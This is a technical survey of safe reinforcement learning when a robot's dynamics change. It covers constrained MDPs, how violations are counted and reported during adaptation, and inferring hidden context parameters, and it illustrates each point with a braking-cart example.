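# Safe online adaptation of constrained policies to new environment dynamics

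## Constrained policies and what happens when the dynamics change

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and a training algorithm adjusts that rule to favour actions that earned more reward. Reward alone is often too crude a guide for machines that move among people or can damage themselves, so engineers add a second signal, called a cost, and set a limit that it must stay within. If the physics changes while a constrained policy is in use, for example because of a wet floor, a heavier load or a broken limb, behaviour that used to keep the cost within the limit may now exceed it. The policy may exceed the limit again while it learns the new physics. Safe online adaptation means learning the new physics during use while keeping the cost within the limit throughout.

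### A cart that has to stop

A cart travels at 3 m/s towards a line and must stop before crossing it. Its state is its speed and its distance from the line, its action is how hard it brakes at each moment, and its policy is to begin full braking 1 m before the line. The dynamics give the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and for the cart they depend on the coefficient of friction between wheels and floor. Full braking slows the cart at 9.8 m/s² times this coefficient. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice that deceleration, which is 0.77 m when the coefficient is 0.6 and 1.53 m when it is 0.3.

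Braking far from the line is safe but slow, and the cart earns less reward the longer it takes to complete a stop. Each overrun has a cost of 1, and the budget is 5 per episode of 100 stops. The policy stops the cart 23 cm short of the line every time on the grippy floor, so it incurs no cost. On the slippery floor, the same policy stops it 53 cm past the line every time, for a cost of 100 per episode, which is 20 times the budget.

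### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual formal model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it as an ordinary decision process (states, actions, dynamics, reward) with one or more cost functions added, each with its own limit. With a single cost $c$, a budget $d$, dynamics $p$ and episodes of $T$ steps, the problem reads

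$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,p)\le d,\qquad J_c(\pi,p)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $J_c$ is the expected total cost of an episode when policy $\pi$ runs under dynamics $p$, and $J_r$ is the expected total reward. A policy is feasible if $J_c(\pi,p)\le d$. Many authors leave $p$ out of the notation because they assume it never changes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes it, which is better here because feasibility depends on both the policy and the environment.

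A common variant lets the episode run forever and multiplies the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. This simplifies the mathematics but makes the budget harder to interpret. At $\gamma=0.99$, a cost incurred 100 steps from now counts only 0.37 times as much as the same cost incurred now.

### What the budget promises

The formula above limits the average cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list this expected-cost constraint among the most popular in the field, partly because it gives cost the same mathematical form as reward. However, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still exceed the limit in many individual episodes. Suppose the cart overruns each stop with probability 0.05, independently of the others. It averages 5 overruns per 100 stops, which exactly meets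 the limit, yet about 38% of its episodes contain six or more.

A stricter constraint applies the budget to the realised cost of each episode. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use has to stay below the charge in its battery until it reaches a charging station. A limit on average energy use would still allow some trips to drain the battery. Wachi and colleagues prove that, if the controller tracks the remaining budget, this kind of constraint is equivalent to requiring that no step cost more than what remains. A cart that has overrun five times has used up its budget and must not overrun again in that episode.

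The strictest version requires safety at every state, so the cart must never overrun the line. That means looking ahead, because a state can be acceptable now and still lead to an unavoidable violation. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that satisfy the constraint now from those where the policy will continue to satisfy it. A cart 1 m from the line and moving at 3 m/s has not crossed it yet. The cart can still stop in time at friction 0.6, but not at 0.3. Lower friction shrinks the region from which the cart can stop, without moving the line.

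A tight enough limit on expected cost also limits the probability of any violation. The probability that an episode contains an overrun is never larger than the expected number of overruns, so holding the expected number to 0.05 keeps at least 95% of episodes free of overruns. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this reasoning into the cost function and points out that the converse does not hold. A policy that overruns ten times in 1% of its episodes and never in the others averages 0.1 overruns per episode, which exceeds the limit of 0.05 even though 99% of its episodes have none. Stricter constraints also tend to lower the reward, as Wachi and colleagues note, so the choice of constraint depends on how bad a single violation would be.

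### How such policies learn

Most policies in this field are neural networks, and most of their training methods derive from policy-gradient methods. These run the current policy, estimate how much better each action turned out than the policy's average from that state (the advantage), and adjust the network's weights to make the better actions more likely. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reuses each batch of experience for several adjustments. To keep these from changing the policy too much, it clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, which removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping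 and −0.39 without it. PPO maximises reward and does not account for a budget.

The Lagrangian method adds one. It replaces the constrained problem with a single objective,

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi,p)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi,p)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

in which the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a price on cost. Training improves the policy at the current price and raises the price when cost exceeds the budget. Fixing the price in advance works badly. When Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle while staying inside a safe zone, a price of 1 produced policies with enormous costs, and a price of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward. An adjustable multiplier finds a workable price by itself, but only the policy at the end of training comes with a promise of feasibility. The combination of PPO with a multiplier usually goes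 by the name PPO-Lag.

Constrained policy optimization, or CPO, is Achiam and colleagues' attempt to keep every intermediate policy close to feasible. At each update it looks for the largest predicted gain in reward among policies that differ little from the current one and whose predicted cost is within the budget. If no such policy exists, it takes a step that only lowers cost. The theory bounds the expected cost of the next policy by

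$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ limits how far the policy may move in one update and $\epsilon_c$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from choosing one action by the new policy and then continuing with the old one. With the plausible settings $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_c$, so the guarantee is loose. CPO did much better than that in simulation, where its cost settled near the limit while a multiplier-based rival repeatedly over- and undershot. It remains a reference point: *CSPO* (2026) still sets it out in detail among the methods related to its own.

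The bound compares two policies in the same environment, so it limits the harm a policy update can do but does not cover a change in friction.

### Why feasibility does not carry over

The expected cost is an average over all the ways an episode can unfold, and the probability of any one of them is

$$\rho(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

with $\rho$ the distribution of starting states. The dynamics enter at every step. A change in $p$ shifts probability from some episodes to others, and if the ones that gain are expensive, the expected cost rises although neither the policy nor the cost function has changed. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, list the usual origins of such a mismatch as an environment that drifts, a simulator that differs from reality, and deliberate attack.

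How much worse can it get? As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove a bound for policies that move from a simulator to a real machine:

$$J_c(\pi,p_{\text{real}})\;\le\; J_c(\pi,p_{\text{sim}})+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_W(s,a)\big].$$

$D_W$ measures the distance between the simulated and real next states, averaged over the situations the policy encounters in simulation, and $L_C$ measures how steeply the expected future cost changes between neighbouring states. At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99, so small errors in each step can add up to a large difference in cost. The bound also requires $L_C$ to be finite, and the cart shows that this can fail. Its policy works down to a friction of 0.46, but at 0.45 it overruns by 2 cm on every stop and the cost jumps from 0 to 100. When the cost jumps like this and no randomness smooths it, even a slight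 change in the physics can cause a large change in cost.

The effect also occurs on real hardware. As and colleagues trained policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, in many simulations with randomly drawn physical parameters, a standard precaution called domain randomization. The policies met the constraint in simulation but clearly violated it on the real machines, over five trials with the car and ten with the robot. The trials are few, but only the physics differed, since the cost function and budget were the same in simulation and on hardware.

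A change in dynamics can also leave the policy safe. At friction 0.9, the cart stops in 0.51 m and stays feasible, but it loses time by braking earlier than necessary.

### Changes of dynamics, reward, cost and limits

The reward, cost function or limit can also change while friction stays the same. The cart's owner might pay more for speed, which changes the reward. Someone might repaint the line half a metre closer, which changes the cost function, or cut the budget from 5 overruns to 2, which changes the limit. In each case, the cart's past experience still correctly describes how it moves, so an engineer who knows the new reward, line or budget could calculate a new braking point without running the cart again. After a drop in friction, that experience is misleading, and the engineer can get the missing information only from the new environment.

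Formal papers define changes in dynamics, reward, costs and limits separately but then often group them together. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) gives each task its own dynamics, reward, costs and limits. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) folds the limit into the cost function and measures the distance between two environments as the largest of their differences in reward, cost, starting states and dynamics. Two environments can therefore be 0.1 apart even if their dynamics are identical.

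Two of the benchmarks that Coursey and colleagues use change the physics. A simulated cheetah or ant loses or regains legs every million time steps, while its speed limit stays fixed. Over the cheetah's tasks, the average total cost was 7,368 for PPO, 831 for PPO-Lag and 496 for CPO, so training with a constraint greatly reduced violations but did not eliminate them. Some of the low costs may overstate how well the method works, since a cheetah that runs badly seldom breaks a speed limit. In the third benchmark, a robot arm must turn off a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, in that order, without tipping a coffee mug. CPO's cost jumped when the task switched from faucet to button. Coursey and colleagues link the jump to changed dynamics in one sentence and to a changed reward in another. The arm and the mug obey the same physics in both tasks, while the goal and the object to be handled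 differ, so the result is mainly evidence about adapting to new goals.

### Learning by acting, and paying for it

After the dynamics change, the controller has to act to find out what changed. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from the premise that prior knowledge of the dynamics is limited, so the agent must learn them through interaction. The cart gets its first reading of the new friction when it brakes, but on the old schedule it brakes 1 m from the line, too late to stop from 3 m/s. It therefore overruns the line once to get that first reading. Five such overruns use up the budget, and neural networks rarely learn from five examples. Coursey and colleagues gave their algorithms a million steps after each change of limbs and also announced each change to them, whereas a cart on a wet floor would get no announcement.

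Ni and Kamgarpour define safe exploration, a demanding standard, as the requirement that every policy the algorithm runs be feasible, not just the final one. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) treats this requirement as the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general. Vignola and colleagues observe that no policy can be certified as safe without some assumption about the unknown dynamics. If friction might be arbitrarily close to zero, no braking point is guaranteed to be safe. If the engineer knows that friction never falls below 0.2, braking 2.3 m before the line is safe from the first stop, though braking this early slows the cart until it learns more.

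A designer can handle a change in dynamics in several ways. The controller can infer the new dynamics from recent experience or probe them deliberately. A safety filter can check the controller's actions. Training can continue during deployment with constrained updates, possibly after meta-learning to speed it up. The designer can also start with a policy cautious enough for every environment they expect, or train a network that adapts from its own history while its weights stay fixed.

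## How violations during adaptation are counted

Safe exploration requires the policy to be feasible at every point. Few algorithms manage this after the dynamics change, so researchers also need to measure how far an algorithm falls short. They use several measures, which can rank two algorithms in opposite orders.

### The measures and two records

In this example, the cost budget is 10 per episode, and records A and B each cover the first ten episodes after the dynamics change. In record A, the first episode has a cost of 40 and the other nine have a cost of 6 each. In record B, every episode has a cost of 11. The common measures have the following values, where $G_k$ is the cost of episode $k$, $d$ is the budget and $K$ is the number of episodes.

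| Measure | Formula | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the final policy | $G_K$ | 6 | 11 |
| Mean episode cost | $\frac1K\sum_k G_k$ | 9.4 | 11 |
| Total cost | $\sum_k G_k$ | 94 | 110 |
| Violation rate | share of episodes with $G_k>d$ | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Mean excess cost | $\frac1K\sum_k\max(0,G_k-d)$ | 3 | 1 |
| Signed cumulative violation | $\sum_k(G_k-d)$ | −6 | 10 |
| Positive-part cumulative violation | $\sum_k\max(0,G_k-d)$ | 30 | 10 |

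Record A passes on mean cost and on the cost of the final policy, and record B fails on both. B exceeds the budget ten times as often as A, but A's mean excess cost is three times as large. As Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, mean excess cost equals the violation rate times the average overshoot of a violating episode. This is 0.1 × 30 = 3 for A and 1.0 × 1 = 1 for B. They found that violation rate and mean excess cost disagreed in two of their five simulated environments.

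Which record is worse depends on the kind of harm. A is worse if the damage rises steeply with the size of the overshoot, or begins only above some threshold. If the cost is heat in a motor, an episode at 11 might shorten the motor's life a little, while one at 40 might burn it out. B is worse if each breach does about the same damage, as when every breach of a noise limit brings the same fine. B is also worse if harm follows the total cost, as wear on a tyre might.

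The comparison also depends on how long the machines keep running. A seems to have adapted, but B shows no sign of adapting. If both keep performing as they did at the end, B's accumulated excess reaches 30 after 30 episodes, which equals A's, and then keeps growing.

### When cautious episodes cancel dangerous ones

Theoretical work usually sums violations over episodes, using each policy's expected cost in place of the realised cost. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, define both a signed and a positive-part version:

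$$V_{\pm}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k,p)-d\big),\qquad V_{+}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big\{0,\;J_c(\pi_k,p)-d\big\}.$$

A bound on $V_+$ is also a bound on $V_\pm$, but a bound on $V_\pm$ does not bound $V_+$. In record A, each episode with a cost of 6 adds −4 to the signed sum. Nine of them add −36, which more than cancels the +30 from the first episode but does not undo the harm done in it. After 1,000 episodes, a policy that alternates between costs of 0 and 20 has a signed sum of zero, although half its episodes have cost twice the budget. Its positive-part sum is 5,000.

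Lagrangian methods are prone to this kind of oscillation. Efroni and colleagues proved that $V_+$ grows no faster than about $\sqrt K$ for their algorithms based on linear programming. For their Lagrangian algorithms, they could prove a $\sqrt K$ bound only on $V_\pm$, which permits endless alternation between 0 and 20. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that such a learner is safe on average while violating its constraints heavily during learning. They also explain how to interpret a bound on $V_+$. For example, if the sum is 100 after 10,000 episodes, at most ten of the policies can have exceeded the budget by 10 or more, whereas a signed sum of 100 does not limit the number of such policies in this way.

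The same paper gives a Lagrangian-based algorithm with a $\sqrt K$ bound on $V_+$ if the learner starts with a policy known to be strictly safe. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) then obtained a bound without cancellation that grows as $K^{0.93}$ for a primal-dual method, which updates the policy and multiplier together. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound on the average violation per episode shrinks by only about half over 10,000 episodes, whereas a $\sqrt K$ bound shrinks to a hundredth of its initial value.

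Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, kept $V_+$ nearly constant. Their algorithm tightens the budget by a safety margin that starts large and shrinks as the learner gathers data. Earlier algorithms also used margins, but their proofs offset the total violation with the total margin, which works only for $V_\pm$. Zuo and colleagues instead make the margin shrink no faster than the learner's errors in each episode. They motivate the stricter measure with power grids, where repeated violations build up mechanical or thermal stress, and with automated anaesthesia, where a few severe violations can do irreversible harm.

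Signed sums are still used. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) proves its main result for a violation measure that permits cancellation, then modifies the algorithm to cover one that does not. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) defines both kinds of measure. A signed sum is the right measure when the budget covers the whole deployment. If a robot has 100 units of battery charge for ten episodes, using less in one episode leaves more for the next, and record A, with a total of 94, stays within the budget.

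Even $V_+$ can miss violations, because it uses expected costs. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, prove that, with high probability, every episode meets the constraint, so $V_+=0$. In each episode, the learner randomly picks either a known safe policy or a new one and follows it to the end. Suppose the safe policy costs 4, the new one costs 22, and the learner knows both costs exactly. It then picks the safe policy two times in three, for an expected cost of exactly 10. Every episode is feasible in expectation, but a third of them cost 22, so the violation rate is 0.33 and the mean excess cost is 4, higher than in record A.

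All these theorems also assume that the dynamics are unknown but fixed. They can describe adaptation after a single change if the count restarts at that change, but they do not cover friction that keeps drifting.

### What benchmarks record

Experimenters have mostly used simpler measures. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robots that perform tasks among hazards. The paper recommended reporting the final policy's reward and cost together with the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of steps. A lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events per step, so training runs of different lengths can be compared.

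They chose to count costs below the budget as well as above it, arguing that equal total costs usually carry equal risk. They also acknowledged that a long run can average away early harm, and that a wildly oscillating run can have the same cost rate as a steady one. With episodes of equal length, the cost rate ranks our two records in the same order as the mean does, so A ranks first.

In their results over 18 environments and three random seeds, with scores scaled so that unconstrained PPO gets 1, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier ended training with a violation of 0.026 and a cost rate of 0.245. The final policy had almost stopped exceeding the budget, but the cost rate does not separate cost within the budget from cost due to violations during training.

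Many later papers focus on the end of training. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used suite, divides episode cost by the cost limit. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), which covers policies learned from recorded data, defines a policy as safe if that ratio is below 1. Record A would score 0.94 and pass. *SB-TRPO* (2025) averages reward and cost over the last 50 training episodes and adds a safety probability, which is the closest of these measures to a violation rate. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) keeps the older distinction, using one cost rate for test runs and another for all of training.

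Among studies of changing environments, Coursey and colleagues report total cost over all training on each task. Kwon and colleagues report violation rate and excess cost as well as mean cost, because their budgets differ between deployments. For example, if one deployment has a budget of 4, another has a budget of 20, and every episode costs 10, the mean cost is below the mean budget of 12, even though every episode in the first deployment exceeds its budget by 6.

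### Choices that change the result

Counting should start when the dynamics change, even if the controller takes several episodes to detect it, because violations tend to cluster just after the change. If the experimenter treats the first episode as a warm-up, record A has no violations. Counting should also run for a length fixed in advance, because the length affects the averages. If both machines run for 100 episodes, each continuing as before, A's violation rate falls to 0.01 and its mean excess to 0.3, while B's figures stay the same. A's total excess remains 30. Counting until behaviour settles could go on indefinitely, because an algorithm may never settle.

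Some papers start counting violations only after learning in the new environment has begun. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna et al., 2021) trains a network to estimate the risk of a violation, using data from environments with various dynamics. It then adjusts the network with a small set of recorded transitions from the changed environment before letting the agent learn there online. The cumulative violation count covers only the online phase, so it excludes any violations that occurred while the small dataset was being collected. Some of those could be real accidents, since the authors suggest accident logs as a source of data.

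Luo and colleagues also end each episode at its first violation. That is sensible if the system can't continue after a crash, but it caps the count at one per episode and removes any information about severity. On a slippery floor, the cart from the previous section overruns all 100 stops in an episode, against a budget of 5. If each episode ends at the first overrun, the count drops from 100 to 1 and the cart appears to be well within budget. Counting overruns per stop instead of per episode would still show that it fails every time. The same effect appears in *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning. Some of its methods end an episode once the cost passes the limit of 25.00, so their reported cost is exactly 25.00.

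Total cost also depends on what one unit of cost represents. In the coffee-mug tasks of Coursey and colleagues, the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, so a mug lying flat adds 90 per step. In an episode of 500 steps, a mug knocked over at step 100 and left there adds about 36,000, and one knocked over at step 400 adds about 9,000. Total cost therefore mostly measures how early the spill happened, whereas a count of spills would treat both cases alike.

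Violations in a simulator harm nobody, so they should not be added to violations on a real machine. Ni and Kamgarpour explicitly allow violations during training in simulation and forbid them during testing in the real world. Most published experiments run both phases in simulation, so the experimenter has to decide which simulated environment represents the real one and count every violation there as if it were real.

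When a safety filter replaces a dangerous action in time, no violation is counted, so the count reflects both the policy and the filter. Luo and colleagues, for example, switch to a recovery policy whenever estimated risk passes a threshold. If the filter intervened 500 times, the task policy might be very unsafe on its own, which would matter to anyone planning to remove the filter or run it with a poorer estimate of risk. Experimenters should report interventions separately from violations, because adding them together would penalise a filter for preventing violations.

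Comparisons are also misleading when algorithms get unequal amounts of experience. Total cost favours the algorithm that ran for less time, while a cost rate favours the one with more uneventful time after it adapted. Plotting cumulative excess against the number of steps removes the need to choose between a total and a rate, since readers can compare the algorithms at any step count both reached. The plot should also show reward, because a low cost may only reflect poor performance.

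Averaging over environments and seeds can cancel out violations, just as summing over episodes can. If a policy has a constraint cost of 5 in each of nine environments and 40 in a tenth, its average is 8.5, which is within a budget of 10, but it violates the constraint in the tenth environment. A constraint that only has to hold on average over tasks would allow this policy.

A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, and a robot's owner gets the outcome of one run, not the average of five. In the coffee-mug benchmark, Coursey and colleagues report a mean total cost for PPO of 112,210, with a standard deviation of 245,724, across three tasks and five seeds. Since cost cannot be negative, a standard deviation more than twice the mean implies that a minority of cases account for most of the cost. The pooled figures do not show whether those cases came from one dangerous task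 or a few unlucky runs.

### Judging the adapted policy or the whole period

There is a good case for ignoring the adaptation period altogether. Adaptation may take ten episodes and the service that follows ten thousand. Over that time, a policy that settles at a cost of 11 builds up an excess of 10,000, against which record A's 30 hardly matters. Avoiding every violation also has a price. Zuo and Stradi measure it as regret, the reward lost compared with the best feasible policy. If the learner starts from a policy that meets the budget with margin $m$, and the safest possible policy would have margin $M$, their algorithm's regret over $K$ episodes grows as

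$$\frac{\sqrt{K}}{M}+\frac{1}{mM},$$

and they prove that no algorithm that stays safe throughout can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. A tenth of the initial margin makes the second term ten times larger, because the learner has to fall back on its cautious policy more often while it explores.

One reason to count every violation is that a violation during adaptation does the same damage as one afterwards. Ray and colleagues argue that a measure of safety during learning should cover all of the agent's actual experience, not just separate test runs. A learner often adds random actions to explore and leaves them out when tested, so the tested policy may be safer than the one that was moving among people. Adaptation may also take up much of the machine's working life. If the floor changes every 20 episodes and adaptation takes ten, the machine spends half its episodes adapting.

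Evaluating only the adapted policy is appropriate when violations during adaptation are harmless, as in a simulator or on an empty test track with an expendable robot, and the policy stops changing before it goes into service. A machine that adapts while in use meets neither condition, so all its violations count, and the adapted policy's constraint cost is useful mainly for predicting future violations.

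### A minimal reporting standard

The log of episode costs already contains most of what a reader needs, so better reporting requires few extra experiments. The simplest remedy is to publish that log. A paper that reports only summary figures should include at least the following:

- The budget and the period it applies to, when counting started, how many episodes and steps it covered, and whether a violation ended the episode. Without these, a reader cannot tell a safe cart from one that crashed at its first stop every time.
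- The violation rate, the mean excess cost and the largest cost of any episode, each computed from realised costs. Record A gives 0.1, 3 and 40, and record B gives 1.0, 1 and 11, which is enough for readers with different harms in mind to reach different verdicts.
- The reward and cost of the adapted policy, with the number of episodes behind them. Ten episodes without a violation sound reassuring, but at 95% confidence they are compatible with a violation probability as high as 26%.
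- Results for each environment and each seed, or at least the worst of them alongside the average.
- The number of filter interventions, and any data from the changed environment that the algorithm used before counting began, with the violations that occurred while someone collected it.

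## Inferring the new dynamics from recent experience

A controller trained to brake on many kinds of floor can adapt to a new floor without retraining if it can estimate the friction from its last few stops. It then brakes as it learned to on similar floors. Adaptation can take only a handful of stops because the controller estimates a few numbers instead of relearning thousands of network weights. However, the designer has to know in advance what kinds of change can occur.

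### The hidden-parameter decision process

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, describe a family of environments that share their states, actions and reward but differ in their dynamics:

$$s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t,\theta),\qquad \theta\sim P_\Theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is a short list of numbers that the controller cannot observe, and $P_\Theta$ is the prior distribution from which they are drawn for each new task. One example is a series of bats with different weights and lengths. Adding a cost function and a budget gives a family of constrained problems. For the cart, the context $\theta$ is the friction coefficient.

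For any fixed $\theta$, the environment is an ordinary decision process, so the controller needs its history only to infer $\theta$. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris fitted a model to seven combinations of pole mass and length, then gave it 50 observations from each of 25 combinations. Its squared error for the pole's angular acceleration was one sixth that of a model that pooled all the data without distinguishing the poles. Killian and Konidaris later made the approach scale better by feeding the hidden parameters into a neural network along with the state and action (*Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, 2017).

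The 2013 definition assumes that $\theta$ stays fixed during a task and that the controller has information about when a new task begins, but the cart lacks this information.

### Estimating the parameters directly

The most literal approach is to train a network to output the physical parameters. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, did this in three steps:

1. They trained a policy in a simulator under many randomly drawn parameters, giving it the true values as extra inputs.
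2. They ran that policy and stored short stretches of states and actions, each labelled with the parameters that had produced it.
3. They trained a second network to predict the parameters from such a stretch. In use, this network produces a new estimate at every time step and passes it to the policy.

With the estimator supplying the parameters, the policy at first performed much worse than it did with the true values. The estimator had been trained only on motion from a policy given the correct parameters, so a small initial error led to motion unlike the training data, which made the next estimate worse. Yu and colleagues generated new data in which the policy acted on the estimator's imperfect estimates, and three to five rounds of retraining nearly eliminated the difference in performance. Their four tasks were all simulated and had no cost budget.

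A single estimate also doesn't show how wrong it may be. If the slippery floor slows the cart at 2.94 m/s² but a noisy sensor reads 3.5, the cart will start braking 1.29 m before the line. It needs 1.53 m to stop, so it will overrun the line by 24 cm.

### Keeping a belief

A controller can instead keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible context. After each transition, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each context by how well that context predicted what happened, then rescales the results to sum to 1:

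$$b_{t+1}(\theta)=\frac{p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,\theta)\,b_t(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,\theta')\,b_t(\theta')}.$$

Suppose the cart's friction coefficient is either 0.6 or 0.3, so full braking slows it at 5.88 or 2.94 m/s². The engineer gives low friction a prior probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. The sensor's deceleration readings have a standard deviation of 2 m/s², and for simplicity every reading is 3.5 m/s². This reading is 1.95 times as likely on the low-friction floor as on the high-friction one, so each stop multiplies the odds of low friction by 1.95.

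| Readings so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in low friction | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

If the cart keeps braking on its old schedule until low friction becomes the more likely hypothesis, it uses four of the five overruns in its budget. If the readings had been 4.0, it would have taken eight overruns. With a sensor that had half the standard deviation, one would have been enough, because each reading would provide as much evidence as four from the original sensor.

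The cart can switch before the belief reaches 0.5, since an overrun is worse than a slow stop. Switching at 0.25 cuts the overruns from four to two. If the cart brakes early whenever the belief exceeds 0.05, it brakes early from the first stop and gets its readings without crossing the line. On a grippy floor the early braking soon ends, because one typical reading of 5.88 lowers the belief to 0.04. The four overruns are therefore due as much to the decision rule as to the noise.

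### Learning a summary of the context

The exact update requires a formula for the dynamics under every context and a sum over all contexts. For a walking robot, the formula is usually unavailable and the sum is too large to compute. A learned encoder replaces both. This network turns recent transitions into a short vector, the latent context, whose entries need not correspond to any named physical quantity.

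Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, introduced one such method, PEARL. Its encoder maps each transition $c_n$ to a normal distribution over the latent vector $z$, with its own mean and spread, and multiplies the results:

$$q(z\mid c_{1},\dots,c_N)\;\propto\;\prod_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal N\big(z;\,\mu(c_n),\sigma^2(c_n)\big).$$

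The product is also a normal distribution. Its mean is an average of the individual means, weighted toward the more certain ones, and its spread shrinks as transitions accumulate. The order of the transitions does not affect the result. The policy receives the current state and a $z$ sampled from this distribution.

VariBAD (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) uses a recurrent encoder that reads transitions in order and updates its summary after each one. During training, a second network predicts the past and future states and rewards of the whole run from that summary, so the encoder has to capture whatever determines them. The policy receives the mean and spread of the latent context instead of a sample, so it can act differently when the context is uncertain.

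The information an encoder retains depends on its training signal. PEARL's encoder learns from errors in predicting reward. *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation* (2023) reports that a latent vector trained only through the reinforcement-learning objective did not predict the dynamics accurately enough, so its encoder learns by predicting the dynamics instead. The training signal matters for a constrained policy because an encoder trained on reward alone may discard a hidden quantity that affects only cost.

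### How the policy uses the estimate

The cart can use the same braking rule on every floor, starting to brake at the stopping distance for the estimated friction plus a margin. When the floor changes, only the estimate changes. A neural policy that takes the context as an input works the same way. Training has already stored the right behaviour for each context in the policy's weights, and the context estimate selects which behaviour to use. *Single Episode Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that earlier hidden-parameter methods trained a new policy from scratch at test time on simulated experience, which was too slow for real-time use. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that PEARL adapts to an environment without changing the policy.

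Fixed weights also rule out an unsafe weight update during deployment, but the policy can still act badly on an uncertain estimate. If a cart assigns a probability of 0.62 to low friction, its average friction estimate is 0.41. A cart that plans for this average brakes 1.11 m before the line, which is earlier than the grippy floor requires but 42 cm too late for the slippery one.

Sampling a context can be worse. PEARL explores by drawing one $z$ and keeping it for an entire episode. If a cart did this with a belief of 0.62 that the floor is slippery, it would assume good grip with probability 0.38. On a slippery floor, that assumption would make it overrun all 100 stops, so its expected cost would be 38. Rakelly and colleagues designed the sampling to find reward, where persisting with a guess is useful.

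A safer policy considers the whole belief. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, define safety as the probability of never entering an unsafe state, given both the physical state and the belief. A cart 1 m from the line and moving at 3 m/s can stop only on the grippy floor, so its probability of staying safe is 0.9 under the prior and 0.38 after four readings, even though its physical state is the same. Li and colleagues prove that the highest achievable probability satisfies a recursive equation, so it can be learned. Their proofs use the exact belief, but their algorithm uses an encoder instead, so the guarantee does not carry over to the algorithm.

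### From errors in the dynamics to errors in cost

An estimate is never exact, so the designer needs to know how much its error can add to the cost. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) splits the gap in value between a simulator and the real world into errors in the reward and in the dynamics. The same split applies to cost, and if the cost function is known and unchanged, only the dynamics error remains.

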